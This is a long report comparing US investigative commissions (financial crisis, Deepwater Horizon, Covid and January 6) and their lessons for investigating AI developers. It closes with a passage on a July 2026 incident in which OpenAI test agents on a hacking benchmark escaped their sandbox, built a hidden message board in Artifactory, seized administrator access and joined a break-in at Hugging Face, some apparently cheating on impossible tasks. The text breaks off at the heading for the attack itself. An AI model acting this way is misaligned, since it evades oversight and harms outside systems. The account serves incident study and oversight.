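The commission voted to delay its report until January 2011 and released it on January 27. All six Democratic appointees supported it and all four Republican appointees voted against it. Thomas, Keith Hennessey and Douglas Holtz-Eakin wrote one dissent. Peter Wallison, a former Reagan administration lawyer who worked at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, wrote another, so the inquiry produced three explanations of the crisis.

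The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. They wrote that the collapse of a housing bubble had set it off, after years of cheap credit, weak regulation and bad mortgages. Three decades of deregulation had removed safeguards, they found, but regulators had also failed to use the powers they had. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and the SEC could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital to absorb losses. The majority also blamed the firms' managers for borrowing too much and understanding too little. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a multibillion-dollar holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention."

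In their joint dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas argued that China, other developing countries and the big oil producers had built up large savings and lent them to America and Europe. Interest rates fell, and investors accepted less reward for taking risks. Banks then concentrated their investments in housing while holding too little capital and relying on short-term loans. When ten large firms failed, nearly failed or had to restructure in September 2008, panic spread to the whole economy. The dissent identified ten causes, and Thomas later said that each was necessary and that together they were sufficient. The dissenters thought the majority had recorded everything that went wrong without identifying which failures mattered.

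Wallison blamed the government's housing policy. As Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas summarized this view, government intervention had inflated the housing bubble, mainly through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought or guaranteed mortgages. Wallison complained in RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011) that his colleagues had produced "a narrative about the financial crisis" rather than a coherent account of its cause. None of the other nine commissioners accepted his theory. His three fellow Republicans thought any single-cause explanation was too simple.

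The joint dissenters' best evidence came from comparing countries. Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland had housing bubbles too, though some of them made little use of the American practice of packaging mortgages into securities. Large banks also failed in European countries with stricter regulation. These facts weaken Wallison's argument, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not run those countries' mortgage markets, and they weaken the majority's emphasis on American deregulation. But they do not refute the majority's view, since cheap credit could explain why so many bubbles formed while poor regulation explained why the American one did so much damage. Still, a factor can contribute to a crisis that would have happened without it, and nobody could test whether stricter mortgage rules would have prevented the one in 2008.

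The reports also had a good deal in common. PBS's *Financial crisis commission strikes some common ground* pointed out that both the majority and the joint dissenters blamed the rating agencies and lenders' falling standards. The dissenters praised the staff's investigative work and said it had helped shape their own conclusions. The reviewer in KUNC's *The Crisis Reports* (2011) thought the reports differed more in style than in substance. The majority's report had more than 500 pages and 6,711 footnotes, while the joint dissent had 26 pages and nine footnotes.

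### Why the commission split

Thomas (2011), in *Statement of Bill Thomas*, blamed the appointments for the lack of a bipartisan report. He told a House committee that the differences of opinion were real but not large enough to make such a report impossible. Because six votes were enough, he said, the majority had no need to seek one. The Republicans first saw the majority's findings four days before the final vote. On December 6, the commission had voted six to four to limit each dissent in the commercially published edition to nine pages, with no limit on the majority's text.

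Holtz-Eakin (2011), in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, gave the same committee a different explanation. He thought the mandate was extraordinarily broad and the timetable very short. He was not surprised by the disagreement, since experts were still arguing about the causes of the Great Depression seven decades after it ended. Thomas, the other Republican, disagreed with him about resources and believed the commission had enough money, time and staff.

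The inquiry also overlapped with a partisan fight over the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform of financial regulation after the crisis. Congress passed it in July 2010, six months before the commission's report appeared. Democrats had written it and most Republicans opposed it. The House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *An Examination of Attacks Against the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011) quotes an email that Wallison sent to Holtz-Eakin the day after Republicans won the House in November 2010. He wrote that their separate statements should not undermine the new majority's ability to change or repeal Dodd-Frank. The staff were partisans themselves, and they did not ask whether the Democratic commissioners had an equal interest in supporting the law.

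The appointments probably explain why neither side compromised, but not why Wallison wrote a second dissent. He rejected his own party's version as well as the Democrats', so he seems to have sincerely disagreed, at least about the causes. If each party had had five members, the Democrats would have needed at least one Republican vote to adopt a report. They could probably have found one among the joint dissenters, who agreed with them about much of what the banks had done, though Wallison might still have dissented alone.

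The financial crisis commission would have found it harder to use the 9/11 Commission's method of telling the story and leaving readers to judge. It was required by statute to explain what caused the crisis, and the parties' views on regulation largely determined which causes they found persuasive. A shared chronology does less to help an inquiry's members agree the more they have to explain why something happened.

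Dodd-Frank was already law and Congress had not asked for recommendations, so the report had no bill to shape, and both sides used it to argue about the existing law. Insurance Journal (2011) judged that the party-line vote undermined the report's impact while regulators were implementing the reforms. The investigation has lasted better than the report's influence. The commission published nearly 2,000 documents and records of more than 300 interviews, and Angelides told HuffPost that it had referred several possible crimes to state or federal authorities.

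### An oil spill commission without subpoenas

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven workers died. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had pumped the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well.

Obama created a commission by executive order on May 21 and appointed all seven members. Its co-chairs were Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator from Florida who was also serving on the financial crisis commission, and William Reilly, a Republican who had run the Environmental Protection Agency and sat on the board of the oil company ConocoPhillips. The commission had six months from its first meeting, on July 12, to report.

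As with the Warren and Three Mile Island inquiries, only Congress could give the commission the power to subpoena private companies. The House passed a bill granting it on June 23 by 420 votes to 1, with 169 Republicans in favor, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 382*. Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, said that without subpoenas the commission risked "allowing BP to write its own history." The debate is in the Congressional Record's *Granting Subpoena Power to Commission Investigating BP Deepwater Oil Spill* (2010).

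The bill would have given the commission less independence than the 9/11 Commission had. The two leaders together, or a majority of members, could have issued a subpoena, but only after notifying the attorney general. He could have blocked it if he thought the testimony was likely to interfere with a criminal investigation or with civil litigation involving the government, and only he could have asked a court to enforce it. Doc Hastings, a Washington Republican who supported the bill, noted that it set no firm deadline for such objections, although the commission had only six months. The Justice Department was already investigating the spill, so it might well have objected to some of the most important subpoenas.

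The Senate never voted on the bill. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The ordinary route would have taken scarce floor time and probably needed 60 votes. James Inhofe of Oklahoma objected first, on June 17, before the House had acted. He said that senators had introduced their version only seven business days earlier and that the Judiciary Committee should look at it, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous-Consent Request* (2010). Jim DeMint of South Carolina objected after the House vote. Karina's *Senator DeMint Objects to Bill the House Passed 420-1* reports that, according to his spokesman, DeMint was acting for other Republicans and did not oppose the subpoena power himself.

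By September 29, when Shaheen made her fourth attempt, the objection had changed. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2010), Tom Coburn of Oklahoma offered to let the bill through if it also created a second commission, which John Barrasso of Wyoming had proposed. Party leaders in Congress would have chosen the second commission's members and Obama only its chairman, much as with the 9/11 Commission. Shaheen had voted for Barrasso's plan in committee in June. But the existing commission was due to report in a few months, and her spokesman called the offer a "poison pill," according to her office's *Push to empower Obama's spill panel fails again*. The bill was still stuck on November 8, when the existing commission's investigators presented their preliminary findings.

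Republicans had complained about the commission's membership from the start. Three of the seven members had publicly opposed new offshore drilling or called for delays, and the commission would recommend drilling policy as well as explain the accident. Only one member had a prominent engineering background, in optics and physics. The 13-member board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had seven experts in engineering or aviation and three other scientists. Obama could start the inquiry a month after the accident because he chose everyone on it, but this also gave his opponents a reason to deny it powers they had been willing to grant other commissions.

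### What the companies gave voluntarily

In late September, Graham and Reilly told reporters that their investigators had "encountered resistance to full responses to their questions." But the companies cooperated to some extent. BP published its internal investigation that month, and Halliburton sent the commission cement materials and test records.

Each company wanted the others to take the blame, so it had some reason to help investigators find fault with them. Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, recalled a Senate hearing at which BP, Transocean and Halliburton had blamed one another. The commission could also follow the public hearings of a joint Coast Guard and Interior Department investigation, which, unlike the commission, had subpoena power. An AI developer investigating its own model may have no rival with records of the same event.

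### The cement tests

Halliburton had used foam cement, which contains tiny bubbles of nitrogen that make it lighter. A light mixture puts less pressure on fragile rock at the bottom of a well. But if the foam is unstable, the bubbles merge or escape before the cement sets, which may leave it too weak or porous to hold back oil and gas.

Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, asked Halliburton for samples of the materials. The commission had Chevron, an oil company with no part in the Macondo well, test them at its cement laboratory in Houston. Gardner sent the commission the results on October 26 in *Cement Testing Results* (2010). Chevron ran nine tests on the mixture and got unstable foam every time, according to ENR's *Fed Investigator Says BP Cement In Macondo Well Was Unstable*.

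Bartlit next asked Halliburton for the records of all its own tests. They showed four stability tests, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. The first two, in February, used a slightly different recipe, and both indicated an unstable mixture. One of two more tests in April also failed. The other suggested that the foam would be stable, but Bartlit could not tell whether Halliburton had seen that result before pumping the cement. He concluded that Halliburton, and perhaps BP, should have considered redesigning the mixture.

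The investigators knew from the laboratory result which records to ask for. The 9/11 Commission had not known to ask for the CIA's interrogation tapes, and the financial crisis commission received far more from Goldman than it could read. Bartlit, by contrast, made a narrow request that Halliburton could not easily misunderstand. Apart from the samples themselves, the laboratory result also did not depend on any company's memory or good faith. The equivalent for an AI inquiry would be to run the developer's model on equipment the developer does not control.

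Bartlit acknowledged that laboratory tests cannot perfectly reproduce conditions in a well. Halliburton objected that Chevron had tested stock materials and not the particular blend from the rig. Chevron also drilled in deep water, so it had some interest in a finding that blamed one bad cement job and not the whole industry. But all nine of Chevron's tests failed, as did most of Halliburton's own, and that is hard to attribute to a slightly different batch of cement.

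Crews are supposed to detect a bad seal before they rely on it, so unstable cement did not fully explain the disaster either. On the day of the blowout, the rig's crew ran a pressure test to check the seal and wrongly decided that the well was secure. The commission could show that they had misread the test but not exactly why, because some of the men who had discussed the result were dead and not every survivor would talk.

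The commission also had to report before engineers had finished examining the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that should have closed the well. Salvage crews raised it in September 2010. The commission published its final report on January 11, 2011. Bartlit's full technical account followed in February, as Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* (2011) announced. The forensic report on the blowout preventer did not appear until March.

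### What the courts added

Criminal and civil cases continued for years after the commission closed. In a plea agreement announced in November 2012, BP admitted to 11 felony counts over the workers' deaths and one count of obstructing Congress by misleading it about how fast the oil was leaking. It agreed to pay $4 billion. In September 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67 percent of the fault, with 30 percent for Transocean and 3 percent for Halliburton. BP later settled the main government claims for $20.8 billion. The judge had to divide responsibility among the companies because the division affected how much each would pay, and he could draw on years of compulsory disclosure and sworn testimony.

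Halliburton's criminal case, in which it pleaded guilty in 2013 to destroying evidence, is the most instructive for an AI inquiry. Before the blowout, Halliburton had recommended that BP use 21 centralizers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the well so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP used six, and Halliburton later cited that decision in its defense. In about May 2010, a Halliburton manager had an employee run computer simulations comparing six centralizers with 21. They showed little difference, and the employee was told to delete the results and did so. A similar deletion followed in about June. Forensic experts could not recover the original simulations.

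These deletions happened around the time the commission was being formed and Congress was debating its powers. Even if the Senate had passed Shaheen's bill on her first attempt, a subpoena could not have recovered files that no longer existed. A company that investigates its own accident creates new evidence, some of which may hurt its case.

### The three commissions compared

| | 9/11 Commission | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Deepwater Horizon commission |
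|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress, 2002 | Act of Congress, 2009 | Executive order, 2010 |
| Party balance | Five Republicans, five Democrats | Six Democratic appointees, four Republican | Seven members, all chosen by a Democratic president; one leader from each party |
| Compulsion | Subpoenas with cross-party support; three issued | Subpoenas with cross-party support; 12 issued by June 2010 | None; the House approved subpoena power but the Senate never voted |
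| Technical testing | None; staff checked testimony against recordings and logs | None; staff relied on documents, data and interviews | Chevron's laboratory tested the cement mixture |
| Vote on the report | 10–0 | 6–4, with two dissents | No dissents |
| Effect | Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies within five months | Little on the main reform law, which had already passed | Congress later directed most of the spill's water pollution fines to restoring the Gulf, as the commission had proposed, but did not raise the cap on oil companies' liability |

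Three cases are too few to show which feature of a commission makes it succeed. The 9/11 and financial crisis commissions differed in party balance, but they also differed in subject, budget and whether Congress had already legislated, so nobody can tell how much the 6–4 appointments contributed to the financial crisis commission's split. The three cases are also unrepresentative, since most commissions never investigate a disaster or become famous.

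Even a few cases can disprove a general rule. The Deepwater Horizon commission's investigators plainly felt the lack of subpoena power, but the commission established an important technical fact without it, so such power is not always necessary. The financial crisis commission had subpoena power and still struggled to get usable documents from Goldman. Its subpoena rule required the political parties to cooperate, and Angelides and Thomas confronted Goldman together in June 2010, but six months later they could not agree on a report.

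## What a bipartisan mandate requires: the commissions Congress declined to create, 2020–2021

Members of Congress tried twice in 2020 and 2021 to repeat the 9/11 Commission, first for the Covid-19 pandemic and then for the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Most of their bills copied the 2002 design, with ten members, five from each side, and a rule that neither side could issue a subpoena alone. None became law, and the Covid bills never reached a vote. The January 6 bill passed the House, but in the Senate the majority that voted to take it up fell six votes short of the 60 needed.

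### Eight bills on Covid-19

*Proposals for a COVID-19 Congressional Advisory Commission in the 116th Congress* (Straus, 2021) compares eight bills from 2020 that would have created a commission to examine the pandemic and the government's response as a whole. Legislators introduced four of them on April 3.

| Bill and main sponsor | Members | Who could issue a subpoena | Final report due |
|---|---|---|---|
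| H.R. 6429, Stephanie Murphy | 10 | Chair and vice chair together, or six members | One year after the first meeting |
| H.R. 6431, Brian Fitzpatrick | 10 | The same | 18 months after enactment |
| H.R. 6440, Rodney Davis | 10 | Nobody | 18 months after enactment |
| H.R. 6455, Bennie Thompson | 25 | Chair and vice chair together, or 18 members | 18 months after the first meeting |
| H.R. 6548, Adam Schiff | 10 | Chair and vice chair together, or six members | October 15, 2021, unless extended |
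| S. 4132, Dianne Feinstein | 10 | The same | August 21, 2022 |
| H.R. 8358, Tom Malinowski, and S. 4666, Robert Menendez | 10 | The same | 18 months after the last appointment, unless extended |

In six of the eight bills, the president would have named the chair and leaders of the other party would have named the vice chair. Each party's leaders in Congress would have named four more members. The bill from Davis, an Illinois Republican, would have had the Speaker of the House choose the chair and the Senate majority leader choose the vice chair. That arrangement was balanced only because different parties controlled the two chambers in 2020. The bill from Thompson, a Mississippi Democrat, gave the president no appointments. The senior Democrat and senior Republican on each of 12 committees would have chosen one member each, and the leaders of a thirteenth committee would have jointly chosen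 the last member. Thompson's bill also required members to have significant expertise, while the ten-member bills only recommended it.

Several sponsors tried to keep the inquiry out of the 2020 presidential campaign. Murphy, Schiff and Feinstein proposed delaying appointments until January or February 2021, although Murphy's bill allowed an earlier start if the health emergency had ended by August. Malinowski and Menendez wanted to wait until the emergency was over. It lasted until May 2023, so their commission would not have had to report until about the end of 2024, after another presidential election.

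Some of the bills also dealt with problems that Kean and Hamilton had faced. Schiff's would have let the commission extend its deadline by 90 days, up to three times, if eight of its ten members agreed, without persuading a reluctant Speaker. Malinowski and Menendez would have required the commission to hire an ethics counsel and send Congress a plan for handling conflicts of interest. They also offered it $50 million, compared with $4 million in Thompson's bill.

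All eight bills died in committee. Straus does not say why, but the politics were unfavorable. President Donald Trump was running for re-election on a record that included his handling of the pandemic, and a bill needed either his signature or enough votes to override his veto. The Democrats who controlled the House could have passed one to put pressure on him, but on April 23 they set up a select subcommittee instead, which they could do without anyone else's agreement. Congress had also created several bodies to monitor the relief money, so leaders could say that oversight was under way.

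Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission's staff, led a private group of experts preparing for a national Covid commission. When Congress did not create one, the 34 members of what became the Covid Crisis Group published a book, *Lessons from the Covid War*, in 2023. They had no legal power to compel evidence, so they relied on public records and people who were willing to talk. Those sources were enough for criticizing how the government had organized its response, much of which happened in public, but they were much less useful for investigating questions such as where the virus came from.

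### A Republican bill and a Democratic draft

On January 6, 2021, Trump supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. About 140 police officers were injured. The House impeached Trump a week later, and the Senate acquitted him in February.

Republicans introduced the first bill for a commission within about a week of the attack. Davis sponsored it with James Comer of Kentucky and John Katko of New York, who had helped Murphy introduce her Covid bill. Just Security's *Pluses and Minuses of Pelosi’s Draft Jan. 6 Commission Proposal* counted 30 Republican cosponsors, including 15 who had voted against certifying the election result and four who had voted to impeach Trump. So in January, a Republican could support an inquiry without taking a side on Trump.

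In *A Proposal for a Commission on the Capitol Siege*, the academics Lin and Zegart (2021) called for a more specific mandate and published their own model bill. They listed ten groups of questions, including what part administration officials had played in inciting the violence. Investigators could use such a list to decide what to cover, but Republicans could have read it as an accusation.

Lin and Zegart's text also shows that the 2002 law is harder to copy than it looks. They kept its rule that the president names the chairman and the Democrats' Senate leader names the vice chairman. Under a Republican president, that rule had given each party five of the ten appointments. Biden took office five days after they published, and the same wording would have given Democrats six, although a separate clause still limited each party to five members.

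Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, circulated her own draft in February for a commission of 11 members. Biden would have named three, including the chair, and each of the four party leaders in Congress would have named two, so Democrats would have made seven appointments and Republicans four. The chair could have issued subpoenas alone. The reviewers at Just Security thought this power was underrated, because the chair could get evidence to the public even if the members later split over the report.

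Mitch McConnell and Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leaders in the Senate and House, demanded equal seats and equal subpoena authority, according to the public radio station WGCU (2021). A Democratic aide answered that the proposal was a discussion draft and that Pelosi had asked them for edits. Peter Wallison, who wrote his own dissent from the financial crisis commission's report, warned that Pelosi's commission was heading for the same fate, according to the survey that Wright introduced. Some Democrats also disliked the draft. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan later said she had opposed it because it favored her own party's appointees.

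Good Morning America reported that by April Pelosi had offered an evenly split commission with equal subpoena power, but the parties still disagreed about scope. Republicans wanted the commission to cover left-wing violence as well, including at the 2020 racial justice protests. *Why a 9/11 Commission-Style Panel Isn't Winning Backers* (Elliott, 2021) reports that Democrats compared this to making the 9/11 Commission investigate the 2001 Cincinnati riots. Seven House committees were already looking into the attack by then.

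### The bill that passed the House

On May 14 Thompson and Katko, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, introduced a compromise, H.R. 3233 (full text in the Congressional Record, *National Commission to Investigate the January 6 Attack on the United States*, 2021). Democratic leaders would jointly choose the chair and Republican leaders the vice chair, and each of the four leaders would name two more members. The bill took its subpoena rule and its ban on appointing current officials from the 9/11 law, but it gave the president no appointments.

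Katko told the House that the bill followed the 9/11 law directly, but the commission would have been weaker than the 9/11 Commission in two respects. It could have asked a court to enforce a subpoena, but it would have had no express power to refer a witness who defied one to a prosecutor. It would also have had to report by December 31, 2021, which Katko said would leave it about six months, while the 9/11 Commission had needed 20.

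Pelosi said Democrats had granted all three requests McCarthy made in a February letter, according to NY1's *Kevin McCarthy announces opposition to Capitol riot commission* (2021). On May 18 he opposed the bill anyway. He objected that it ignored other political violence and duplicated the Justice Department's criminal investigation, a review of the Capitol's security, and the work of two Senate committees (Axios' *McCarthy comes out against bipartisan deal on Jan. 6 commission*, 2021). That night Trump called the commission a "Democrat trap," GPB reported.

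McCarthy also had a personal interest, because he had argued with Trump by telephone during the attack and was an obvious witness. Katko said the commission would decide whether to subpoena McCarthy and that both sides would have to agree, according to WISH-TV's *McCarthy won’t support Jan. 6 commission, sides with Republicans downplaying insurrection*. McCarthy would have helped choose the commissioners who made that decision.

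The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, allowed no floor amendments. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 3233* (2021) records four Republican attempts to get amendments a vote, each of which failed 4–9. The amendments would have required the chair and vice chair to agree on staff, moved the report's deadline up to November 1, added the 2017 shooting at a Republican baseball practice to the mandate, and barred interference with criminal investigations.

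The next day's debate was mostly about the same complaints. Dan Bishop, a North Carolina Republican, asked how a commission with "an all-Democrat staff" could be bipartisan. The bill let the chair appoint staff in consultation with the vice chair and under rules the members agreed on. Thompson replied, correctly, that the 9/11 Commission had hired its staff the same way. In 2002, though, the rule had favored the Republicans, who held the chair. After the arguments over Zelikow, both parties had reason to think the choice of staff director mattered.

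Katko pointed out that the bill's scope included other violence "relevant to" the attack, and said he hoped the commission would look at the baseball shooting. Chip Roy of Texas argued that existing House committees had enough power to investigate. Katko answered that prosecutors could not recommend how to protect the Capitol. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia predicted that the media would use the commission to "smear Trump supporters and President Trump for the next few years."

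The House passed the bill on May 19 by 252 votes to 175, according to the Congressional Record. Every Democrat who voted supported it, as did 35 Republicans, one in six of the Republicans who voted.

### Six votes short

Senators can filibuster most bills by refusing to end debate, and it takes 60 of the 100 to stop them through a vote called cloture. The same rule applies to beginning debate on a bill, and the bill to create a January 6 commission failed at that stage on May 28, 2021, when 54 senators voted for cloture and 35 against (LegiScan, *Votes*). Six Republicans voted with the Democrats to end the filibuster, which KUAF (2021) called the first by Republicans of Biden's presidency.

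Eleven senators, nine Republicans and two Democrats, did not vote, according to Darnell (2021). Cloture needs 60 votes however many senators turn up, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. But the bill would still have failed with better attendance. The Daily Journal put Republican support at seven, apparently including one senator who missed the vote. Those seven and all 50 members of the Democratic side would have given the bill 57 votes.

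McConnell gave his reasons the day before, in a speech reproduced in *McConnell Strongly Supports January 6th Investigations, Opposes Extra Commission* (Senate Republican Leader, 2021). He said that police had already arrested more than 440 people, that Senate committees were conducting bipartisan inquiries, and that the impeachment trial had dealt with Trump's role. He doubted that a commission would find "crucial new facts." He also called Pelosi's first draft "laughably rigged" and said the new text was still unfair "under the hood." Democrats had dropped the 7–4 split weeks earlier, but their opponents were still using it as an argument.

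His point about duplication had some merit. On June 8 two Senate committees published a joint report on the security failures, which the Senate Republican Leader's office welcomed. But criminal trials and a security review would not explain why so many people had come to the Capitol ready to fight. Some Republican senators had dropped the same objection to a 9/11 commission in 2002, after seeing how poorly the Joint Inquiry was going.

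Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, proposed an amendment to meet the objections about staff and timing. It would have required the chair and vice chair to appoint staff jointly, and closed the commission 30 days after its report instead of 60, according to Bangor Daily News' *Susan Collins working very hard to flip GOP holdouts on imperiled riot* (2021). Republicans had said they feared the work would run into the 2022 midterm elections. Even with 60 days to close, the commission would have ended by early March 2022, eight months before the elections, unless Congress extended it as it had the 9/11 Commission.

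The Senate never began debate, so it never considered her amendment. A senator who objected only to the staffing rule or the closing date could have voted to begin debate and then tried to change them. Most Republicans did not vote to begin debate, so those details probably weren't the main obstacle.

### The select committee

The House could investigate without the Senate, and on June 30 it voted to create a select committee. Pelosi would appoint all 13 members, five of them after consulting McCarthy, according to the Congressional Record (2021). The chair could issue subpoenas alone, and the committee had no deadline (Talking Points Memo's *New Resolution Reveals Shape And Power Of Jan. 6 Select Committee*). The commission that Republican leaders had turned down would have had a closing date and given them half the seats and a veto over subpoenas.

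McCarthy proposed five members. Pelosi rejected two, and McCarthy withdrew the other three. The committee ended up with seven Democrats and two Republicans, Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger. Pelosi chose both Republicans, and both had voted to impeach Trump. The committee subpoenaed McCarthy and Trump, but neither testified. It held most of its televised hearings in the summer before the 2022 midterms and published its report that December, shortly before Republicans took control of the House.

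That result looks bad for McCarthy and McConnell, but it let them call the committee partisan, which would have been much harder with a commission on which their own appointees held half the seats. A party that expects an inquiry to go badly for it may prefer one it can dismiss to one its supporters might believe.

### Why equal seats were not enough

Equal seats and shared subpoena power won the votes of 35 House Republicans and a few Republican senators, who would probably have rejected a commission split 7–4 in favor of Democrats. But most Republicans voted no, even though their leaders had got the balance they asked for.

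Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, said after the vote that Republican senators feared anything that might upset Trump would hurt them politically, Good Morning America reported. Schumer was not neutral, but Greene had said openly that she expected the commission to damage Trump, and other Republicans had talked about the midterms. Some opponents may have sincerely thought another inquiry unnecessary, and one failed bill is not enough to determine how much each reason mattered.

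In 2002 a very similar design won 90 votes in the Senate. Neither party had reason to expect all the blame, the victims' families were pressing for an inquiry, and the sponsors had attached it to a bill the White House needed. In 2021 the central figure was a former president who still dominated one party, and the commission's supporters brought it to the Senate as a separate bill that Republicans could block with little political risk. An AI developer belongs to neither party, so an inquiry into one might meet less resistance, unless a president had promoted its system or decided not to regulate it.

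### What a commission needs to become law

A commission needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate in practice, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A president who opposes it can therefore demand changes before signing, as Bush did over the chairmanship. The House majority is usually the easiest part. The House passed the 9/11 amendment, the subpoena bill for the Deepwater Horizon commission and H.R. 3233, but the last two failed in the Senate.

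A single senator can block unanimous consent, as the Deepwater Horizon bill's sponsors found, so a commission needs senators from both parties unless one party holds 60 seats. It also needs leaders who are willing to schedule a vote, and none of the Covid bills reached one. Attaching the proposal to a bill that has to pass is not essential, but it gives opponents more to lose by blocking the commission.

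### What a commission needs to work

The conditions for a good inquiry are less clear-cut, because commissions have managed without several of them.

| Condition | Evidence from the cases | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced appointments | The 9/11 Commission agreed at 5–5 and the financial crisis commission split at 6–4, but nobody dissented on the Deepwater Horizon commission, which one president appointed | Helpful; close to necessary if the inquiry will judge politicians |
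| Shared control of subpoenas | The 9/11 Commission issued three under such a rule; the January 6 select committee issued many without one | Helpful for winning votes, not for getting evidence |
| Shared control of staff | The 9/11 law gave the chairman the final say, and Kean chose to share it | Helpful |
| An agreed scope | The parties settled one in 2002 but never did for January 6 | Necessary |
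| No members with a stake | Kissinger resigned rather than name his clients; a leader of the Deepwater Horizon commission sat on an oil company's board, and it still finished its work | Necessary for public trust, not for finishing a report |
| A reporting date both sides accept | The 9/11 deadline fell in an election campaign; H.R. 3233 and Collins's amendment both set December 31, and the bill still failed | Helpful |

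Sharing control of subpoenas helps make a commission acceptable to both parties, but it also lets each party's appointees protect its leaders. Under H.R. 3233, at least one Republican appointee would have had to agree before the commission could subpoena Trump, which PolitiFact called a significant obstacle. Shared control does less damage when the main witnesses work for a company that neither party feels obliged to defend.

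People with a stake in an inquiry can still choose its members even if they are barred from serving on it. McCarthy is the clearest example, but Lin and Zegart also wanted to know which intelligence warnings had reached the leaders of both parties in both chambers, and those four leaders would have made every appointment under H.R. 3233. Congress could have given some of the appointments to people outside politics, but its leaders would have had to give up power over an inquiry into their own conduct.

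A deadline that suits both parties may be too early for the investigators. The reviewers at Just Security doubted that any commission could finish by December 2021, because prosecutors would still be using much of the evidence, and they noted that Kean and Hamilton had recently warned against artificial deadlines. Schiff's Covid bill sensibly required eight of ten votes for an extension. That would have taken support from both parties' appointees, so neither party alone could have prolonged the inquiry into a campaign.

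### Party balance and technical independence

Critics can fairly object that party balance is the wrong kind of independence for a technical inquiry. Whether a batch of cement is stable does not depend on who appointed the person testing it. A commission of five Republicans and five Democrats would count as balanced even if none of them knew enough to question an engineer, or if all of them had ties to the same industry. Straus warns that on a divisive subject, equal numbers can encourage partisanship and leave neither side with a majority to act. The Three Mile Island commission had no party balance by design, and it had a nuclear engineer who could get a regulator to admit his mistake.

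Defenders of party balance can reply that it is meant to help get the commission through the Senate and make the findings harder for either party to dismiss, not to establish technical facts. Wright argues that perceived legitimacy is central to the commission model's appeal. Inquiries into technical accidents also tend to end up examining the government's role. The inquiry into a stuck valve at Three Mile Island criticized the federal regulator, and a president who had appointed that regulator's leaders might have resisted the conclusion.

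The reply is convincing about the commissioners but not about the people who do the technical work. The Deepwater Horizon commission's finding on the cement was persuasive because it came from a laboratory, and it would have been just as persuasive from a commission split 5–5. Congress could keep equal appointments and still require technical knowledge and rules on conflicts of interest. The eight Covid bills already contained suitable language for each of these, though no single bill had all three. Thompson's required expertise, and Menendez's and Malinowski's had the ethics counsel and the equal seats.

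## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and how it was investigated

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not told them to do it and did not find out for a week. OpenAI, three outside researchers, members of Congress and the state of California have all looked into the incident, but no commission has investigated it. These inquiries give some idea of how much outsiders can learn when the developer holds most of the evidence.

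### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well AI models can break into software. In each exercise, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag," a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI said in a technical report on August 26 that it ran the exercises with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the open internet.

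About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside report published the same day. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards.

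An estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's exercises are impossible because the specified flaw does not offer a way in, which the developers had not intended. An agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget has plenty of time to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22 percent (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

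### Warning signs from May to early July

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a storage system from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file behind. Four days later another agent needed a missing file, reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it, and left a note in Artifactory asking them to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became an unsanctioned message board.

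OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around May 26, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and the next day a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory. Responders then found user accounts and programs that the agents had installed.

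OpenAI took the system offline on July 5, preserved its storage and opened a rebuilt version the next day. It blocked the route the agents had used and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

The repair was quick and competent, but the responders treated the problem mainly as a security flaw in one system. The research model had been training during the weeks when the first message board existed, and its agents soon found another way to leave messages.

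### The attack, July 7–13

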